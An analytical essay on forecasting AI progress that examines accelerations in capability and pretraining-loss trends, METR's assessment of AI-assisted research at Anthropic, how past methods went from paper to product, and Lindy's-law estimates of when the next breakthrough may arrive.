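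Epoch AI admits that its split between reasoning and other models isn't clean. Within the same few months, companies used more inference compute, applied much more RL and began to have their models write out reasoning. Crediting faster progress to "reasoning models" therefore combines the effects of all three changes.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) splits the data by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that extends into 2026, and finds that the 2024 acceleration was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which overtook the others and became the frontier. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but the slope of their trend roughly doubled in late 2025. If so, the cause in 2024 was something OpenAI did before its rivals, which fits large-scale RL better than it fits anything the whole industry shared, such as cheaper chips.

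*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes the acceleration to RL compute catching up with pretraining compute, and predicts a one-time effect that moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year. When the horizon doubles every 3.5 months instead of every seven, it gains a year on the old trend for each year the fast pace lasts. By the end of 2025 that pace had lasted about two years, so the horizon was already about two years ahead of the old trend, which is more than the predicted effect. The acceleration could still be temporary.

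### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's source code. Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt common limits based on such measurements. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In 2026 it fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Perplexity expresses the same uncertainty as a choice among equally likely tokens, and it fell from 2.7 tokens for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model.

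*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten.

Scaling laws alone would predict the opposite. If loss follows L = E + A · C^(−a) and the logarithm of compute grows by g each year, then

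yearly fall in loss ≈ a · g · (L − E)

Each year's fall in loss is proportional to the loss remaining above the floor E, so it shrinks as the loss approaches E. With the invented law used earlier (E = 1.7, A = 0.4, a = 0.15) and compute growing fourfold a year, the loss falls by 0.075 in the first year, 0.061 in the second and 0.050 in the third. The fall speeds up only if compute grows faster or better methods and data change the curve.

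The years before 2026 were also unusual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training. The large GPT-4.5, from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, so part of the fall in 2026 only brought the loss back to a level OpenAI had reached before it returned to smaller models. A trend line through only the models that set a record low would bend less than one through all the models.

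A rough calculation shows how unusual each period was. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. Assume that GPT-4 had ten times the effective compute, and that every further tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same amount. OpenAI's pace in 2026, a fall of 0.156 a year, then requires effective compute to grow about 90-fold a year, while its earlier pace of 0.022 a year requires less than twofold growth. The usual rate is about 13.5-fold a year, if compute grows 4.5-fold and pretraining software improves threefold. On a logarithmic scale, the 2026 pace was about 1.7 times the usual one, and the earlier pace was about a quarter of it.

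If GPT-4 instead had 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, the figures would be about 2.5 times and a third. The calculation also ignores that the curve flattens, so the true figures for 2026 are probably higher. Still, much of the sevenfold contrast comes from how little the loss fell before.

gw (2026) would expect this. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then finished a model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI could then improve quickly by applying unused research and compute. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is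 definitely right, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It deserves that status because it needs no new kind of progress. It also implies that the fall will slow once OpenAI has caught up.

### Possible faults in the loss data

The loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts 5% more text in each token, a model that predicts the text as well as before will have a 5% higher loss, for example 0.96 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for this. Such an error would hide some progress in 2024 and make the early line too flat, but it couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

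Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but points out that OpenAI describes the held-out data as small. The sample is also all code. If OpenAI added more code to its training data, or more code in the style of its own engineers, the loss on this sample would fall faster than the loss on other text. Losses on several kinds of text would show whether this happened, and OpenAI presumably has them.

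### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's reading that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different data, so the levels aren't directly comparable. The difference in shape is some support for gw, since a company that never fell behind had less catching up to do.

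Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25. Fourfold growth a year from there would put a frontier model in 2026 at about 10^27, so unusually large training runs can't explain the Claude models that advanced the frontier with under 10^26. But Kaplan's figure doesn't include experiments, and he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

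The most detailed study of a company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

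Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

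METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would have added about 0.7 and other factors about 0.2. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

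*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that the data in the published chart also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had ruled out a jump alone, but not a jump followed by a steeper slope. On this reading, part of the acceleration was a one-off gain from a larger model.

nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's break was the same RL speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, and nobody credited AI researchers with the first case. The parallel is striking, but Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed. The explanation therefore needs RL at a much larger scale to have arrived only later that year. RL also can't explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, if it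 really did.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Crossing it requires progress twice as fast as the fastest earlier sustained rate and a plausible link to AI automating research. Public estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they don't establish that Anthropic has crossed it.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

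Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to take a different view in an interview that The News International covered in late November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if progress would otherwise have slowed, or if the gains came after the October report. But the report should count for more than his remark because it refers to a measured index.

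### Why the capability indices didn't bend

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows capabilities starting to improve faster in February 2026, when OpenAI's loss may have begun to fall seven times as fast. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest a reason. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so either ability can raise the score, but the loss reflects only how well a model predicts text.

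For example, suppose OpenAI's models gained 15 points on the index in 2025, 3 from better prediction and 12 from better use of output, and another 15 in 2026, 10 from better prediction and 5 from better use of output. The loss would fall much faster in 2026, but the index would rise at the same rate as before.

There is good evidence that pretraining loss misses much of the gain in capability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss still gain ECI points about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss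 on code, web pages or other text.

METR's hypothesis is weakest on timing, because it requires gains from output to have slowed just as gains from prediction sped up. That is plausible, since RL compute couldn't keep growing tenfold every few months, and a company that moves chips and staff back to pretraining will have fewer for RL. But METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports, and the hypothesis remains a guess.

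There may also be less to explain. If progress on the index had risen from 15 to 20 points a year in February, the total by November would be less than four points higher than at the old rate, a difference that is easy to miss. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the title of their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

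### Which causes the data exclude

The table compares five possible causes of the three accelerations.

| Possible cause | Capability scores from 2024 | OpenAI's loss in 2026 | Anthropic's scores from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | Possible, through RL and inference | Steady growth excluded; a sudden increase possible | Faster growth in training compute unlikely; more compute for experiments possible |
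| A new method | Likely | RL excluded as a direct cause; a new pretraining method possible | Possible |
| Better data | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| AI doing the research | Practically excluded | Possible | Plausible, and METR's main explanation |
| A fault of the measure | Possible in part | Possible in part | Possible in part |

Compute is hard to rule out as a cause because companies disclose so little about it. For 2024, a reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. The cost data discussed earlier suggest they don't, so more expensive reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause. RL compute remains a candidate, but it grew so fast because companies had found a method worth scaling, and the data can't separate the effect of the compute from that of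 the method.

Better data could have contributed to all three. Patel and Han, whose small-scale experiments favoured data over model design, cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by testing one dataset after another. AI research may therefore have contributed by producing better data. RL can also affect the pretraining loss indirectly if companies use reasoning models to write or select text for the next pretraining run.

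AI can't have caused the acceleration of 2024, because coding agents were still too weak. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI labour didn't cause Anthropic's speed-up, progress must have become easier, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster. He takes the result as evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, on which extra research labour barely helps. Google DeepMind's index stayed steady, which shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without progressing noticeably faster.

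Flaws in the measures are unlikely to fully explain any of the three cases. Progress sped up on several measures in 2024, and OpenAI's large fall in loss coincides with much stronger models. But these flaws could account for much of the size of each change, which is what a forecaster extrapolates.

OpenAI could narrow down the possible explanations by publishing the training compute behind each point on its curve. If it also trained a model with its 2025 methods and data at 2026 scale, that model's loss would show directly how much of the fall came from compute.

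## Tracing past breakthroughs from first idea to product

If a new training method changed capability trends in 2024, its ingredients had been public since early 2022, and a forecaster who recognised them then would have had more than two years' warning. Earlier launches can show how long a method usually takes to reach users and where it tends to start. Because it is easy to pick cases that suit a favourite theory, we should set the rule for choosing them before we examine any.

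### Five methods and the rule behind the list

A method is on the list if it meets three conditions:

1. It changed the architecture, the training signal or the place to use compute in language models.
2. The first paper to make it work in a modern neural network came out in 2017 or later.
3. By the end of 2025, at least two leading developers offered it in widely used products.

Deep research, which involved training a model to research questions on the web, counts as a breakthrough only under a loose definition, because it was mainly a new application of reasoning training. Others might also count image input or looking up documents before answering.

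The list can at least be compared with one someone else made for another purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives three landmarks since 2017: the Transformer, learning from human feedback (together with chatbots), and chain of thought. All three are in the table below. The blog dates human feedback to 2022, when the product came out, but the main paper is from 2017. Using the launch date hides the five-year delay between paper and product, which a forecaster wants to know.

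In the table, a "convincing large result" means the first strong demonstration on a language model close to the best of its time. Rivals have caught up when another company offers the public something roughly as good.

| Method | First paper | First convincing large result | First widely used product | Paper to product | Rivals caught up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017, Google | GPT-3, May 2020, OpenAI | ChatGPT, November 2022, OpenAI | 65 months | About 4 months |
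| Learning from human preferences | June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | InstructGPT, March 2022, OpenAI | ChatGPT, November 2022, OpenAI | 65 months | About 4 months |
| Mixture of experts | January 2017, Google | Switch Transformer, January 2021, Google | Mixtral, December 2023, Mistral | 83 months | About 2 months |
| Reasoning in text | January 2022, Google | o1, September 2024, OpenAI | o1, September 2024, OpenAI | 32 months | About 4 months |
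| Web research | December 2021, OpenAI | WebGPT, December 2021, OpenAI | Deep research, February 2025, OpenAI | 38 months | Under 1 month |

Several entries are debatable. Google built BERT, a Transformer, into its search engine in October 2019, so the Transformer's delay could be counted as 28 months instead of 65. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly used mixture of experts, which would cut that technique's delay to 74 months, but OpenAI never confirmed the report. Google also launched a product called Deep Research in December 2024, two months before OpenAI launched its own.

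The median delay is 65 months, or about 52 if ChatGPT counts only once. The methods from 2021 and 2022 took roughly half as long as those from 2017, but part of that difference comes from the rule for inclusion. A method from January 2022 can be on the list only if it reached a product within 47 months, so the difference doesn't by itself show that ideas now reach users faster.

### How much of the delay was waiting for compute

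Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues trained their largest Transformer in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It slightly outscored the best earlier combination of models on English–French translation, using 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP of training compute, about a fiftieth as much as that combination. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 14,000 times as much as the Transformer.

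Companies didn't have to wait for all of that growth, because the Transformer experiment was small even for 2017. The largest system in the paper's comparison used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, so GPT-3 took about 260 times as much compute as a big training run of the time. At 4.5-fold growth a year, an increase that large takes 3.7 years. OpenAI managed it in 35 months, so the time needed to scale up can account for all of that first period.

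Scaling up accounts for less of the 30 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT than of the period before. Astral Codex Ten writes that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up. If scaling up ended with GPT-3, its share was 54%. The model behind ChatGPT, from the GPT-3.5 series, finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). Counting the time until then raises the share to around 85%, but that time should count only if GPT-3 was too weak to make a good assistant.

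The work on human preferences suggests it wasn't. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and asked which behaviour was better. A second network learned to predict the choices by giving each clip a total reward R:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(R1) / (e^(R1) + e^(R2))

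If the network gives the clips rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. RL then trained the agent to earn high predicted rewards. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a scoring formula. None of this work involved language. The group credited its basic approach to papers from 2012 and 2014.

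Nearly five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. People preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The final training of the large version took 60 petaflop/s-days, 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. The method had lacked a language model worth steering until OpenAI had GPT-3 in May 2020. OpenAI spent the remaining time collecting data, making the method work on general requests and deciding to release it.

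Mixture of experts was held up by something else. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trace the idea to 1991. Their version has up to thousands of small networks, called experts, and a gate that picks a few of them for each token:

y = Σ G_i(x) · E_i(x)

E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and G_i(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert the gate doesn't pick. The model can therefore have far more parameters without using much more compute per token. One version beat the best published language model with 6% of the computation.

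Despite this result in January 2017, there were still obstacles to general use. Chips work efficiently on large batches, but the gate breaks batches up. If it sends each of 1,000 tokens to 4 of 256 experts, an average expert receives only about 16. To make the batches larger, the group pooled tokens from many machines, which requires a large cluster and a lot of traffic between chips. The gate also tended to send tokens to the same few experts, so the group added a penalty for uneven use.

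These problems are more about engineering than total FLOP. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites several works on running experts efficiently, including a 2022 system for adapting the method to large clusters. According to *The DeepSeek Series*, DeepSeek adopted its own version of the method in 2024 and scaled it to 671 billion parameters that December.

From the start, written reasoning worked only in large models. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked solutions in front of a question so that the model would write out its steps before answering. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on school mathematics problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored lower than without them. When the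 model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, it got extra computation but its accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit came from the content of the steps.

Two months later, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a training method. A model answers many questions with written reasoning, and the procedure keeps only the responses that reach the right answer. It fine-tunes the original model on them and repeats the cycle. When the model gets a question wrong, the procedure gives it the correct answer and has it generate reasoning that leads there. Without that hint, the model could learn nothing from questions it always failed.

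Zelikman and colleagues point out that this method approximates RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek later used the same basic reward for R1-Zero, though its training algorithm, GRPO, also makes wrong answers less probable. Zelikman's 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on a set of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. GPT-2 was too weak to start the cycle even on arithmetic.

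So the principle was public 30 months before o1. A shortage of RL compute can't explain much of the delay, since R1's training took only about 5% of the chip-hours of its base model. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 in March 2023, 18 months before o1. GPT-4's training data may have included too little mathematics and code, or nobody may yet have found a stable RL training recipe. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 to tell.

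Web research by AI became practical only with reasoning models. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links and quote passages. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 6,000 demonstrations and collected 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a model trained on the comparisons rated highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

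Reinforcement learning (RL) later became central to deep research, but it added little in 2021. People preferred the RL-trained model's answers to those of its starting point 58% of the time, compared with 68% when the best of 64 answers was chosen. Combining the two methods didn't help significantly more, so the main models didn't use RL. A forecaster reading *WebGPT* could have predicted the product but would probably have discounted the training method behind it. Deep research came out less than five months after o1.

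Compute was therefore the main cause of the Transformer's delay, at least until GPT-3. It delayed the other methods mostly indirectly, because they were not worth using without a strong base model or a large cluster.

### Who had the ideas and who launched them

OpenAI launched the first widely used product in four of the table's five rows, but it wrote only one of the first papers by itself, the one on web research. Researchers at Google or DeepMind worked on the other four, including the paper on human preferences that OpenAI and DeepMind wrote together, but neither Google nor DeepMind launched first in any row.

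This was partly a choice. When ChatGPT came out, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback and could search the web. DeepMind had decided not to release it for safety reasons. Google was still testing another chatbot, LaMDA. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview. It also released an early version of o1 while it was still working to make the model easier to use.

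Researchers also blur the division between originators and launchers when they change employers. OpenAI often used ideas from elsewhere, but it had hired some of the people who knew them best. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 preferences paper at DeepMind and later co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote the Transformer paper at Google, and OpenAI lists him among the contributors to ChatGPT. It also lists Barret Zoph and Liam Fedus, who co-wrote Google's Switch Transformer paper.

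The pattern is weaker than four rows out of five suggests, because ChatGPT fills two of them. If BERT in Google's search engine counts as the first Transformer product, and Google's Deep Research as the first of its kind, then OpenAI led in only two rows. A safer conclusion is that the laboratory with the first paper often isn't the one with the first successful product. Each launching company had a strong model and was willing to release the result, which seems to have mattered more than having the idea.

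### How long the lead lasted

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the early version of o1 and 46 days after the full one. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out that R1 showed users its reasoning, while OpenAI had hidden o1's. Hiding it didn't protect OpenAI's lead for long. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

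The small amount of money needed is consistent with the method's history. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described o1 as a specialised extension of a prompting trick that people had been using for about two years. Competitors already had most of the components, and they learned from o1 that combining them worked.

ChatGPT's technical lead was about as short as o1's. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and it was at least comparable with the model behind the original ChatGPT. But OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day, and rivals needed about a year to match it. GPT-4 depended on a very large pretraining run, while o1's advantage came mainly from a method that took little compute to apply. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that a lead in compute is harder to copy than a lead in method.

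Epoch AI concluded in its review of 2025 that new frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. Denain and Wu (2026) write in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that trailing developers can catch up by reading papers, picking up rumours, studying how a leading model behaves and training on its outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

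A company doesn't win over a rival's users just by matching its model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's users at around one billion, long after rivals caught up with the first ChatGPT. Forecasters can expect a new method to spread within months, but they can't expect customers to switch as quickly.

### Methods that did not take over

The rule admits only successes, so all five methods succeeded. A forecaster reading papers in 2017 would have had to separate them from candidates that looked just as promising. Vaswani and colleagues mention three other designs, all using convolution, that also tried to avoid reading a passage strictly in order: the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S. ConvS2S, from Facebook, came out a month before the Transformer paper, and a combination of ConvS2S models nearly equalled the Transformer's English–French score,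 though with far more compute.

| Candidate | What it promised | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| ByteNet and ConvS2S (2016–2017) | Faster training through parallel processing | Transformers replaced them in language modelling |
| Capsule networks (2017) | Recognition of objects from how their parts fit together | A small research field, with no known role in leading models |
| RetNet (2023) | Transformer-like quality at lower inference cost | Related ideas survive in other designs; it did not replace the Transformer |
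| State-space models alone (Mamba, 2023) | Constant memory and cost per token, however long the text | Companies use them in hybrids with attention, but no leading laboratory has disclosed a top model without attention |

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, introduced the 2017 version of capsule networks with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst at Google. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents whether part of an object is present and how it is positioned. Capsules for parts send their output to the capsule for a whole object when their predictions about it agree, so a nose and a mouth in the wrong positions shouldn't count as a face. The networks worked well on handwritten digits but less well on more varied images. Reaching agreement also took several rounds of calculation, which existing chips were poorly suited to.

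State-space models are a more serious challenge. In the simplest form, they update a fixed-size memory h with each new token x and compute the output y from it:

h_t = A · h_(t−1) + B · x_t,  y_t = C · h_t

Mamba lets B and C depend on the token, so the model can store some information and ignore the rest. Its compute per token stays constant, while attention's grows with the length of the text. But, as with an LSTM, everything has to fit into a fixed-size memory, and these models are worse at copying exact details from far back. Adding a few attention layers largely fixes this, which is why AI21, Nvidia and others have built hybrids.

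Two of the six entries in the table, the Transformer and mixture of experts, became standard. The true success rate is probably far below a third, because the table includes only the famous failures. A full list of architectures that somebody hoped would replace the standard one would be much longer.

It is also too early to call every entry a failure. In 2020, mixture of experts was three years old and hardly any products used it. If Mamba took as long to reach products as mixture of experts did, it would get there in November 2030.

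### Why the next case may look different

"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) reported the hardware, training time, learning-rate formula and test results. OpenAI gave no such details for o1, and outsiders waited four months for DeepSeek to describe a comparable method. If the next method starts inside a company, the first paper may appear only after the product, or not at all.

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls DeepSeek's decision to let outside scientists examine its models "a rarity for an AI company". Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Rivals matched o1 quickly while much of the relevant research was still public, so catching up could take longer if fewer companies publish. Leaks, staff moves and training on other models' outputs would reduce that delay.

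The means of testing ideas are also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The middle row includes experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the first row. Epoch AI's mid-range estimates for that model are about 63,000 H100 chips running for 122 days at $2.12 per chip per hour, for a total cost of roughly $390 million.

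The totals come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors, with projections for the last quarter. OpenAI had also spread part of its research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted a reported $1 billion as $2 billion. Without that adjustment, final runs would be about 12% of research and development spending instead of 10%, and most of the money would still have gone to finding out what works.

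Denain and Wu found similar proportions at two smaller companies, using documents from their stock-market listings. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Followers should need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't, and the comparison is weak evidence either way because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. The difference in total spending is clearer, with OpenAI spending about 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

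Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These figures include inference, which took about half of OpenAI's compute that year.

As Sutskever pointed out, developing an idea doesn't require the largest machines. Zelikman and colleagues used an open model and skipped a thorough search for the best settings because they lacked the compute. But the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final training runs in 2024 would pay for about 15,000 runs at R1's reported cost. A company like that can test thousands of ideas, including other people's, and keep the results to itself. University researchers may still write the first paper on a method, but they are less likely than such a company to learn whether it works at scale.

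The next breakthrough could go from first idea to product faster. Astral Codex Ten argues that companies have already done the scaling up that took most of the time before ChatGPT, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough compute. That is plausible for a method like the Transformer, which mainly needed more compute. Having the compute ready would have helped less with mixture of experts, which needed years of engineering, or with web research, which needed reasoning training to come first.

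## Forecasting where the next breakthrough will come from

In a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a simple way to estimate how soon a new method will arrive. He is answering people who think language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a person can, and who conclude that AGI must be far off. He replies that even if AGI needs a discovery as big as the Transformer, that discovery could be close.

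### A base rate from Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something which has already lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Suppose the Transformer stays the latest discovery of its size for T years in all, and that today is a random moment in that period. If a years have passed, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within x years if T is at most a + x, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + x). The chance of that is

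P(successor within x years) = 1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

Nine years after the Transformer, the chance of another discovery as big is 25% (3/12) within three years, 50% (9/18) within nine, and 75% within 27. For a discovery as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He concludes that people waiting for a new paradigm should still give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

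A different assumption gives the same formula and lets us count more than one event. Suppose discoveries arrive at a constant average rate, and that every rate seemed equally likely before we looked. If k more discoveries followed in the T years after the one that starts the clock, then

P(at least one within x years) = 1 − (T/(T + x))^(k + 1)

With k = 0, this is Lindy's law. The table applies it to Alexander's own landmarks, including human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024.

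| What counts as a breakthrough | Clock starts | Later events | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something as big as deep learning | 2010 | 0 | 6% | 16% |
| Something as big as the Transformer | 2017 | 0 | 10% | 25% |
| Any landmark, counted from deep learning | 2010 | 3 | 22% | 50% |
| Any landmark, counted from the Transformer | 2017 | 2 | 27% | 58% |
| Something as big as reasoning models | 2024 | 0 | 33% | 60% |

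The three-year figure ranges from 16% to 60% even though people agree on the facts. Most of the spread comes from how they define "paradigm", so a forecast that doesn't define the word is close to useless.

Growth in the number of researchers matters too. If research effort grew by 20% a year (an invented figure), the nine years since 2017 would contain about 4.4 years of work at today's rate, and the next three would contain about 4.0. Using effort instead of time in Lindy's formula then raises the chance of a breakthrough in those three years from 25% to nearly half. But if ideas are getting harder to find, and a year of work now yields 2.7 times less than it used to, the chance falls back to 25%. Alexander thinks these two effects have roughly cancelled in the past and that AI labour will now speed up progress, so he treats the law as a useful upper bound on the wait. That seems too strong,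 since the formula leaves a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years.

There are other reasons for caution. People are asking this question in 2026 because language models have become so capable, and that timing may be related to how far we are into the Transformer's period of dominance. Its successor may also already be published but unrecognised, as the Transformer largely was in 2018. And the next big discovery needn't be the one that AGI sceptics think is missing. If only half of such discoveries would supply it, the chance of finding it within three years drops from 25% to 14%.

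### Whether new methods arrive when old ones stall

Alexander also claims that the timing hardly matters. In his view, AI companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he thinks they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will continue from where it left off. If he is right, a forecaster could extrapolate the present trend without knowing what will sustain it.

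Reasoning models are his best example, since they kept OpenAI's systems improving while its pretraining loss hardly changed. But the method took OpenAI years to develop. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's o-series models, described its history in an interview reported by 许 in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*. He said that in early 2019 Sutskever told the staff they needed to train a huge generative model on all the data they could get, and then train it with RL. OpenAI released o1 more than five years later.

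The Transformer fits the claim less well, because researchers adopted it while LSTMs were still improving. A worse problem is that Alexander's own list goes from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010, and for much of those 43 years neural networks were stuck and nothing got them moving again. He could fairly reply that nobody then had large laboratories full of half-developed alternatives, but then the claim depends on a good candidate being nearly ready when progress stalls.

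New companies are also less cautious than he expects. Tworek agrees that large laboratories prefer the safe route of scaling, and he left OpenAI to found Core Automation, which is looking for a replacement for the Transformer. He thinks that new architectures failed to spread partly because each took so much work to code and test, and that coding agents have reduced that work.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

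None of the best-known forecasts of a stall included a probability, and few included a date, so we can only check them claim by claim.

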